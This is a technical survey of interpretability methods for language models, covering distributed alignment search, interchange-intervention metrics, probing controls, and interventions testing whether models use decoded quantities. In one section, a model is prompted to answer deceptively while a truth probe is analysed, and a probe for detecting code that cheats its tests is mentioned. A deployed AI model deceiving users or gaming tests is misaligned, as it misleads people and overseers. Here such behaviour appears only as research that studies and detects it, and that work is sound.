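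To find $Q$, the researcher starts with random directions and prepares a set of base and source pairs. For each pair, the causal model supplies the answer $y^*$ that the network should give after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts $Q$ to make those answers more probable, by minimising

$$L(Q) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_Q\left(y^*_{b,s} \mid b, s\right)$$

where $p_Q$ is the network's output distribution after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed. On the network that compared four objects, where DAS reached 100% for the model with both matches, an exhaustive search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%.

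The researcher still has to choose $r$. If it is too small, the subspace may miss part of the variable, and if it equals the full dimension, the method reduces to a whole-vector swap. Trying every value of $r$ for a 1,024-dimensional vector would require training DAS 1,024 times at each site. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed the need to choose $r$ with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with its directions.

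Boundless DAS rotates the whole vector and gives each variable a block of the rotated coordinates, with boundaries $b$ and $b'$ that can move during training. Coordinate $k$ gets the weight

$$M_k = \sigma\left(\frac{k-b}{\beta}\right)\sigma\left(\frac{b'-k}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 inside the block and close to 0 outside it. The swap mixes $M_k$ of the source coordinate with $1-M_k$ of the base coordinate. At first the edges of the block are soft, so gradient descent can move them. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the edges, and the final test uses only weights of 0 and 1.

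### Measuring the effect of a swap

The usual score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, which researchers call interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For $n$ pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = H_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the network $N$ and the causal model $H$ agree after the swap, and 0 otherwise.

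IIA doesn't measure how close the model came to giving the expected answer. The logit difference is a finer measure that compares the raw scores, or logits, the model gives to two answers before the softmax. If $y_b$ is the base's answer and $y_s$ is the source's, the difference is $\text{logit}(y_s) - \text{logit}(y_b)$, which is positive when the source's answer scores higher.

Arora and colleagues use the log odds-ratio, which compares the model's preference before and after the swap:

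$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{swap}}(y_s \mid b,s)}{p_{\text{swap}}(y_b \mid b,s)}\right)$$

The log odds-ratio equals the logit difference after the swap minus the logit difference before it, so it is zero if the swap has no effect. Suppose the model first gives "are" a probability of 0.90 and "is" 0.10, and a swap changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The swap fails under IIA because "are" is still more likely, but the log odds-ratio is about 2.0. Another swap that moves the probabilities from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55 succeeds under IIA, although its log odds-ratio is only about 0.4.

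The finer measures compare only the answers that the researcher has named, and a swap may push the model towards a different answer. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) swapped a subspace for the carry in two-digit addition and scored the same swaps in two ways. When they considered only the sum with the carry and the sum without it, the model preferred the predicted sum 71.3% of the time. When they let the model write any answer, it produced the predicted sum only 46.3% of the time, often because it wrote a number that was neither of the two sums.

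### When a swap that does nothing scores well

IIA can also be high for a swap that has no effect. Suppose the causal model predicts an unchanged answer for 60 of 100 pairs, and the network normally answers correctly. A swap that does nothing gets those 60 right and the other 40 wrong, so its IIA is 60%. If a second swap succeeds on half of the 40 and leaves the other 60 answers unchanged, its IIA is 80%, although it works on only half of the pairs where the answer should change.

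One remedy is to rescale the score so that doing nothing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

$$\frac{\text{IIA} - \text{IIA}_{\text{nothing}}}{1 - \text{IIA}_{\text{nothing}}}$$

The second swap then scores 0.5.

Muratore and Mathis report an extreme case from the indirect object task in *MIB*, where the two variables are the repeated name's position and its identity. Without any edit, GPT-2 scored 33% for position and 100% for identity, because changing the identity alone should never change the answer. No method can improve on 100%, so IIA can't show whether a method has found the identity variable.

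*MIB* instead scores this task by the squared error between the logit difference after each swap and the value the causal model predicts, so lower is better. For the name's identity, the error was 5.39 with no edit and 3.69 with a random subspace. The published score for DAS is 2.08, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they ran it again. This finer measure reveals an effect, but a random subspace accounts for a good part of it.

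Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by using only pairs with different answers, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". But these pairs can't show whether a swap changes answers that should stay the same. Testing that requires pairs with the same answer as well, and researchers should report the scores for the two kinds of pair separately.

### A price range in Alpaca

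Wu and colleagues were the first to apply this approach to a large general-purpose language model. Earlier studies had used small networks trained for a single task. Wu and colleagues chose Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows written instructions. They told it to answer "yes" if an item cost between two amounts and "no" otherwise, and then gave it the price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. They kept the difference between the two amounts between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made more errors with narrower or wider ranges. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

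They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary.** One variable records whether the price is above the lower limit. The last step checks the upper limit.
- **Left and right boundary.** Two variables record whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The answer is "yes" if both are true.
- **Midpoint distance.** The variable is the midpoint of the range. The answer is "yes" if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range.
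- **Bracket identity.** The variable is the range itself, and the last step checks whether the price falls inside it.

A single pair can separate the first two from the others. Suppose the base has a range of 3.00 to 8.00 and a price of 2.00, and the source has a range of 4.00 to 7.00 and a price of 9.00. The correct answer to both is "no". The source's price is above its lower limit, so swapping that fact into the base should change the answer to "yes", because the base's price of 2.00 is below its upper limit of 8.00. Swapping in the source's range should leave the answer at "no", since 2.00 is outside 4.00 to 7.00. Swapping in the source's midpoint should also leave it at "no", because 2.00 is 3.50 from the new midpoint of 5.50, and half the width of the base's range is only 2.50.

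Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS at seven layers, from layer 0 to layer 30, and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They trained it three times at each site and kept the best result. The floor for each hypothesis is the IIA obtained with random subspaces. The last column of the table rescales the highest IIA so that the floor becomes 0 and Alpaca's own accuracy, 0.85, becomes 1.

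| Causal model | Highest IIA | Approximate floor | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Scores above 1 are possible because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than the original input did.

The boundary variables appeared at layer 10 and token 75, shortly after the price in the prompt. Effects were much weaker at the next few tokens, and the variables reappeared at the last token, from which Alpaca produces its answer. For the model with two boundaries, IIA at layer 10 and token 75 was 0.83, and it fell to 0.53 when a random rotation replaced the learned one. Where the search succeeded, each variable occupied only 5 to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

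The experiment gives good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the limits before it answers. It doesn't settle whether the one-boundary or the two-boundary model describes Alpaca better. The one-boundary model scored slightly higher, but Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once is harder, and the two-boundary model also includes the comparison with the lower limit.

The evidence against the other two causal models is weaker. The search began at the first digit of the price, so it couldn't have found a range stored at the earlier tokens that state the limits. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may miss variables the network stores in a highly non-linear way.

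### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Each Alpaca prompt contains a single question, so the experiment can't show what else a swap changed. Huang and colleagues developed RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models") in 2024. This test, which is part of *MIB*, includes questions about several facts that a model has learned about the same thing.

The version in *MIB* uses cities and three attributes: continent, country and language. Suppose the base is about Paris and the source about Tokyo, and the researcher swaps the part of the activation that should hold the continent. The prompt "Paris is on the continent of" should now lead to "Asia". If the prompt asks for the language of Paris, the answer should still be "French", and if it asks for the country, the answer should still be "France". The prediction is therefore

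$$y^* = \begin{cases} \text{the source city's value} & \text{if the prompt asks about the swapped attribute} \\ \text{the base city's value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, and half ask about a different one. Half of the source prompts ask about an attribute other than the one in the base prompt, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. The attribute must therefore be recoverable even from a source prompt that doesn't ask about it.

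The two halves detect opposite failures. Replacing the whole vector may turn Paris into Tokyo, which gives the right continent but also changes the language. A swap that does nothing keeps the language but leaves the continent unchanged. For the continent in Gemma-2, the whole-vector swap scored 62% at its best layer, and Muratore and Mathis got the same score from a random subspace. Both scores are above 50%, probably because many pairs of cities are on the same continent and so have the same answer.

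DAS reached 85% on this variable. It scored 67% for the country and 70% for the language, compared with 51% and 55% for random subspaces. The three attributes are therefore partly separable, but many swaps either fail to change the intended answer or change one that should stay the same. The overall score doesn't show which failure is more common.

### How the methods compare

*MIB* compares most of the methods on the same tasks and pairs. For neurons, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features, it learns a mask that selects the best ones for each variable, so these methods also get some guidance from the causal model. The table gives IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The scores come from the latest version of *MIB*, as quoted by Muratore and Mathis, who added the last row.

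| Part to swap | Position of the correct option (Gemma-2) | Carry in addition (Llama-3.1) | Continent (Gemma-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 37 (56) | 63 (70) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 61 (62) |

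DAS did best overall. *MIB* notes that this isn't surprising, because only DAS, among these methods, uses the causal model to guide how it builds its directions. DAS also trains on nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures. Its lead over neurons still shows that these variables lie along directions that combine many coordinates.

A less expected result was that selecting features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations into meaningful parts, generally worked no better than selecting ordinary neurons, and often worse. The test used publicly available autoencoders trained on general text, so others might do better. Still, it shows that a feature can have a plausible description without being a good place to intervene on a particular variable.

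The carry was hard for every method to locate. In Gemma-2, DAS reached only 35% at its best layer, compared with 26% for a random subspace. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or that they store it non-linearly. Llama-3.1 represents a multi-digit number as a single token, whereas Gemma-2 uses one token per digit.

Arora and colleagues test probe and difference-of-means directions, which *MIB* doesn't. They used 29 tasks, mostly about grammar, and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and swapped a single direction each time. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average log odds-ratio was 10.74 for DAS, 3.66 for probes, 3.17 for the difference of means and 0.03 for a random direction.

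Another method, linear discriminant analysis, adjusts the difference of means for the spread of the activations to separate the two classes better. It scored only 0.29, so a direction that separates two values well can still be poor at changing the model's answer.

However, DAS is powerful enough to impose arbitrary links between inputs and outputs. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for this, probes scored highest at 4.24, and DAS scored 3.34.

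Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on DAS in the *MIB* tasks. Their method, described in *From Directions to Regions*, divides activation space into many regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. They learn the regions without labels, then use the causal model to select the parts to swap. The method beat sparse autoencoders on every variable they tested. It also beat DAS on the continent variable, with 85.7% against 84.2% in Gemma-2 and 81.6% against 81.1% in Llama-3.1, but did worse than DAS on the other variables. Both leads over DAS are small, and Shafran and colleagues took the DAS scores from *MIB* instead of rerunning it.

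In the same study, using only the centres of the regions made almost no difference for continent, country and language in Gemma-2, but it cut the score on the multiple-choice task from 80% to 39%. The model's information about a city seems to depend largely on which region an activation is in, while the position of an answer depends on finer differences within a region.

Muratore and Mathis kept the linear subspace but trained it differently. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, instead of a complete causal model. The training targets come from the network's own output probabilities. At the best layer, this method matched or beat the published DAS scores on most of the multiple-choice and addition variables, but it scored lower than DAS on all six RAVEL comparisons.

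Part of its advantage came from more data and longer training. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same training budget for the position of the correct option, DAS scored 91.7% and theirs 90.2%. In their tests, carefully pairing base and source inputs mattered little during training. Shuffling the pairs lowered the score by at most 1.3 percentage points, while drawing the sources from a smaller pool lowered it by 5.6.

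The largest gains over DAS came from a 2025 competition that used the *MIB* tasks. Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear functions to DAS and raised its best scores in Llama-3.1 from 83% to 89% for the continent, from 64% to 79% for the country and from 70% to 79% for the language. The version they tested on the carry scored 65%, the same as DAS. The organisers caution that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, so the higher scores need further controls before they count as evidence of better explanations.

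## Checking that a decodable quantity is one the model uses

A probe needs only recorded activations, whereas every swap needs another run of the model, so researchers often probe first and intervene only where a probe succeeds. But a successful probe satisfies the information condition without testing the use condition. This is easiest to overlook when probes find every step of a known formula in the expected order. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) describe networks where probes found such a sequence, and then test whether the networks use those steps.

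### Extracting a digit in another number base

Each prompt gives a decimal number $N$, a number base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 at the right. The network has to write the digit at that position when $N$ is in base $B$. For example, 500 in base 16 has the digits 1, 15 and 4, because 500 = 1×256 + 15×16 + 4, so the answer for $D=1$ is 15. The general solution is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

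where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod $B$" means taking the remainder after division by $B$. In the example, $B^D$ is 16, $N/B^D$ is 31.25, rounding down gives 31, and the remainder of 31 after division by 16 is 15. The formula suggests a staged algorithm that computes these quantities one after another.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting weights, with $N$ from 0 to 999 and $B$ from 2 to 30. They kept every combination of 100 values of $N$ and 5 values of $B$ out of training and used these combinations for the test. The networks answered 99.83% of these prompts correctly on average, so they weren't recalling answers to particular combinations. The test doesn't show that they could handle values of $N$ above 999.

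Darade and Thorat then fitted linear probes to the residual stream at every position and layer. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average. For comparison, they also fitted a linear regression to predict the same quantities from the three input numbers.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | Probe $R^2$ | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
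|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | The $D$ digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | The $D$ digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | The $D$ digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | The first output digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The power appears first, then the quotients, and finally the answer at the output, as expected if the model uses the staged algorithm. In the regression, a simple correlation with the inputs explains only part of the probes' success.

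### What a network holds before training

Darade and Thorat repeated the probing on the same networks with their initial random weights. The intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for $B^D$ at layer 0 and 89% for the answer at layer 9, but never more than about 33% on average for the quotients at the $D$ digit.

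An untrained transformer can carry such quantities because its attention heads still mix information from different positions, and its feedforward blocks compute many arbitrary non-linear combinations of the result. A regression on 384 of these numbers can often approximate a quotient, even though the network has not learned to divide.

Language models show the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes comparing each probe with probes on randomised copies of the network. If $k$ of $R$ randomised copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

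$$p = \frac{1+k}{R+1}$$

so 20 copies are enough to reach a value below 0.05. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer, but no layer differed significantly from 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

The other layers may still contain the information. A word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word alone, and that information survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much decodable information training has added, which can be very little even when training has clearly worked. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) gives an extreme example from a transformer that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.581 before training and 0.586 after, although only the trained network could generate useful molecules.

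A model can also learn to encode a quantity before its output reflects it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the language model Pythia-1B less than 1% of the way through its training. Linear probes could already decode the subject's number, but the model's unembedding matrix didn't yet turn it into the right verb, and the model preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers multiplied the same final activation by the unembedding matrix from the end of training, the preference changed to "are".

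### Blocking what the output reads

In the base-digit task, the order of the prompt allows a direct test of whether the model uses a quotient. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the $D$ digit comes last, just before the marker that starts the output. Only the $D$ digit and the output positions therefore have access to $N$, $B$ and $D$ together. If the model computes a quotient at the $D$ digit and uses it, the quotient must reach the output positions through attention.

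Darade and Thorat blocked this route by zeroing the attention from the output positions to the $D$ digit in some layers, leaving all other attention in place.

| Layers blocked | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–9 | 1–9 | 2–9 | 4–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 99.83 | 73.08 | 55.85 | 32.06 | 35.06 | 91.04 | 99.75 |

With the route open only in layers 0 and 1, the networks still answered 91% of prompts correctly. Closing layer 1 as well reduced this to 35%, close to the result with the whole route blocked. (Guessing the digit position may account for much of what remains, since numbers below 1,000 have at most three digits in base 10 or higher.)

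Attention in layer 1 reads the state that layer 0 produces, so the output depends mostly on the state at the $D$ digit very early in the model, before the quotient probes peak. This fits poorly with the staged algorithm but doesn't refute it, because the quotients were already highly decodable in the earlier layers. Blocking shows that the output depends on information from the $D$ digit, but it doesn't identify that information.

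### Replacing what the output reads

To find out, Darade and Thorat replaced the information on this route. An attention head uses a position's key vector to set how much weight the position gets, and its value vector to set what the position passes on. They ran a second prompt, recorded the keys and values at its $D$ digit, and had the output positions of the original prompt read those instead. They left the state at the original $D$ digit unchanged. They call the second prompt (the source input) the donor, which is convenient here because "base" already means the number base.

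Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone with those from donors that differed only in $D$ changed the answer to the donor's in 67.63% of cases and left it unchanged in 25.11%. The share of answers that changed to the donor's varied across the three networks (81%, 79% and 43%). Layer 1 is therefore important, but other layers also carry information about $D$.

The decisive experiment replaced the keys and values in every layer and used three donors for each prompt, which differed from it only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$. Take $N=500$, $B=16$, $D=1$ as the original prompt, with the answer 15. What the network should write after the replacement depends on what the route carries:

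| Donor's change | Route carries the rounded quotient | Route carries $B^D$ | Route carries only $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ becomes 100 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| $B$ becomes 10 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| $D$ becomes 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2s arise because the output still receives $N=500$ and $B=16$ from elsewhere in the prompt. A donor with $B=10$ would supply a quotient of 50, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 16. If the output received $B^D=10$, it would divide 500 by 10 and reach the same result.

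The results matched the last column. When the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the model kept its original answer in 100% of cases. When the donor differed only in $D$, the model switched to the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases and never kept the original. The output therefore reads which digit the prompt asks for but does not read the power or the quotient, although a linear probe can find both at the position the output reads from.

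This rules out the staged algorithm on the route from the $D$ digit to the output, but not everywhere in the network. The output positions may receive $N$, $B$ and $D$ separately and then compute the power, quotient and remainder there. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output combines the three numbers.

The researchers also looked for places where the numbers might combine before the output. Working backwards from the output, they kept only the attention links whose removal reduced accuracy. About 28% of the possible links between positions were enough for 93.40% accuracy, and the links for $N$, $B$ and $D$ stayed mostly separate until the output. This kind of search finds one sufficient set of links, and others may exist.

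It is also unclear why the $D$ digit holds quotients that the output doesn't use. Darade and Thorat suggest that this may be a side effect of the architecture. A transformer applies the same feedforward weights at every position, so weights that help compute the answer at the output may produce related quantities at other positions.

### A truth probe and the features that change the answer

While the base-digit networks are small and perform one task, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a general model with 9 billion parameters, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False". Their probe for truth is a single direction $w$ in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Removing this direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements,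 so the model uses at least some of the information along it.

To find out which parts matter, they used a sparse autoencoder. If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i$ and the strength $f_i$ in the activation $h$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and separately by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ affects the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time and measured the effect on the model's answers and on the probe's score.

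| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Strongest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features best aligned with the probe shifted its score more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, which Tiwari and colleagues required before interpreting any result. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes didn't make the model more honest.

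The top row limits how broadly the paper's title can be read. Those features also came from the probe, but they were selected using their strength $f_i$ as well as their alignment. A feature can point in the probe's direction but rarely be active, so removing it does almost nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence against identifying causes from a probe's weights alone, but much weaker evidence against using probes to find candidates. The contrast was also smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing features high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%.

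### An answer that is decodable during reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If a probe can decode the final answer halfway through, the model may have already decided on it. But Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that the probe may instead be detecting the next word, because just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name.

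They separated the two explanations with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, using only cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. At these positions they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would mention and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was similar.

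A low score could mean that the probe was too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to the activations and trained the probe again. With the vector at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy rose to 31.7%, so the probe would have detected a signal of that size and kind. It might still have missed an answer that the model encodes differently.

The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. Probe accuracy was 63 percentage points above its baseline for the final answer, compared with 23 points for the next option mentioned. The final answer was decodable even before the model had referred to any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The higher accuracy for the final answer also does not show that the model had settled on an answer, because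 no intervention tested whether the model used the decoded information.

### A steering test that failed its own check

Han and colleagues attempted such a test on Qwen3.5-4B. They pushed the activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. The push was 40% of the activation's length, a value they had set on separate data. As a check, they had specified in advance that steering towards a different candidate at the place where the model writes its answer should change that answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the whole steering test uninterpretable.

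If steering in the middle of the reasoning leaves the final answer unchanged, the model may not use the decoded quantity at that point, or steering may not alter the quantity in a way that later layers respond to. The check tried to rule out the second explanation by steering where an effect should be easiest to produce. Steering failed even there, so its failure elsewhere would not show whether the model uses the quantity.

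Steering before wrong candidates changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code wasn't simply inactive. But the method had failed its check, so these few changes are poor evidence that the model uses the quantity. Han and colleagues had set the rule beforehand, which kept them from trusting the method only when they liked the result.

Han and colleagues then ran an exploratory test in which they replaced the whole layer-20 state before a mention of one candidate with the state from before a mention of another in the same text. The next mention changed to the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This suggests that the state controls the next name more than the decision, but they had not decided in advance how small an effect would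 count as none. The swap's success is also roughly what one would expect, since it replaced the whole state.

Tiwari and colleagues had a similar failure with a probe that detects code that cheats on its tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original activations. They drew no causal conclusion because most of the signal lay outside the features they could remove.

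### From a probing claim to a claim about use

Before intervening, a researcher needs to know that the probe's score reflects the trained model. Besides untrained networks and raw inputs, a useful comparison is a probe trained on meaningless labels. *Inside the Loop* (2026) shuffles the labels and reports the difference in accuracy, called selectivity:

$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

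*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses a more demanding control for subject-verb agreement. Its control labels depend only on the last token before the verb and ignore the subject's number. A probe that learns these labels well can memorise links between words and labels, and may have memorised the real labels too. As the chain-of-thought study shows, the researcher should also probe the same position for any other quantity that could explain the score.

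The intervention then has to act where the model would use the information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could partly decode how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the directions they found from the residual stream barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link reduced it by about 1 point.

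Finding no effect at one site doesn't show that the model ignores the information at another. When Sharma and colleagues removed probed directions from the vectors that determine attention, the share of attention going to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. Some of this drop may be due to general damage, since they removed up to half of the 64 dimensions.

A finding about one network may not hold for another. In a subject-verb version of the task, Sharma and colleagues blocked the link from subject to verb in layer 1, which reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth also used layer 0 and failed only when they blocked the link in both layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar difference between two larger models that process images and text. Probes for spatial information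 succeeded in both models, but intervening along the probed direction had the intended effect in only one.

To show that a model uses a quantity, a researcher therefore has to intervene on that same model, at a site from which the information can reach the answer. The prediction should distinguish the quantity from its ingredients, as the donors for $N$, $B$ and $D$ did. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect, and the model should still produce valid answers. If the intervention changes nothing, the researcher also has to show that it works in a case where an effect is expected, and to choose that case before seeing the result.

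## Telling an answer worked out in steps from one recalled whole

With factual questions, recall is the obvious suspicion. Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can reach "Austin" in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas. It may instead have a stored link that leads from Dallas, in a question about capitals, straight to Austin. Each of the two steps is itself a recalled fact, so the explanations differ only in whether the answer depends on an intermediate value. The causal model for the two-step route is

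$$S = \text{state}(\text{city}), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{capital}(S)$$

If the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, replacing its representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If it recalls a stored link from Dallas to Austin, it has no variable for the state, so the answer should stay "Austin".

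As with the sums, "Sacramento" is weaker evidence if it is also the source's own answer. A source that asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland, instead of the capital, avoids this problem:

| What the replaced activation holds | Source asks for the capital | Source asks for the largest city |
|---|---|---|
| The US state | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| The finished answer | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
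| Nothing that the network uses | Austin | Austin |

### Replacing Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's feedforward blocks using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt and grouped related features by hand. One group was active in many contexts related to Texas but not to any particular city. Another, which they called "say Austin", raised the probability of the word "Austin".

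In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these and the Texas features lead to "Austin". But the graph describes the substitute network, which reproduces Haiku imperfectly, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Haiku itself. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, the Texas features weakened, and the model's top answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).

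To make the swap, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features they had found on a similar prompt about another place. Without intervention, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%.

| Place in the source prompt | Replacement for Texas | Strength of the added features | New top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
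| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't produce these answers. The last three are especially strong evidence of this, because the prompt still contains the word "state" but the later layers retrieve the capitals of a province, a country and an empire.

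The evidence has gaps. Every source prompt asked for a capital, so each new answer was also the source prompt's own answer. Lindsey and colleagues did separate the California features from the "say Sacramento" features, but the separation depends on labels they assigned by hand. They also describe their examples as successes and report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

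"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concludes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut when it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The evidence for the shortcut is a direct connection in the attribution graph from the Dallas features to "say Austin", which none of the swaps tests separately. When California features replaced the Texas features, "Sacramento" had 97% of the probability, which left at most 3% for "Austin", so the shortcut was too weak to preserve the original answer. But the swap pushed the Texas features below zero instead of just switching them off. This may have lowered the probability of "Austin" more than the absence of Texas would, and so hidden part of the shortcut's effect.

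### How often models use the intermediate step

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one late neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is consistent with the model having completed the first step but not the second, although the word "state" in the question may also encourage that answer.

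Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran a larger survey of 100 questions, half about capitals of US states and half about capitals of countries. They had a language model label and group the features active in Gemma-2-2B, and the labelling model produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Switching this group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its strength raised it, even on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. The labelling model also received the prompt, which may have biased it towards the expected intermediate step. Like erasure, turning features up or down doesn't test whether the model switches to a particular new answer.

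In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) replaced features for all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states. This redirected Gemma-2-2B to the other state's capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features. For each pair, they tried replacing the features for the city, the state, the capital and every combination of these, searched for a suitable strength, and counted the best result. The random features were given a similar search, so the difference between the figures is real. But replacing the features for the capital would also redirect a model that had only a stored link from city to capital, so the experiment doesn't show what share of answers go through the intermediate state.

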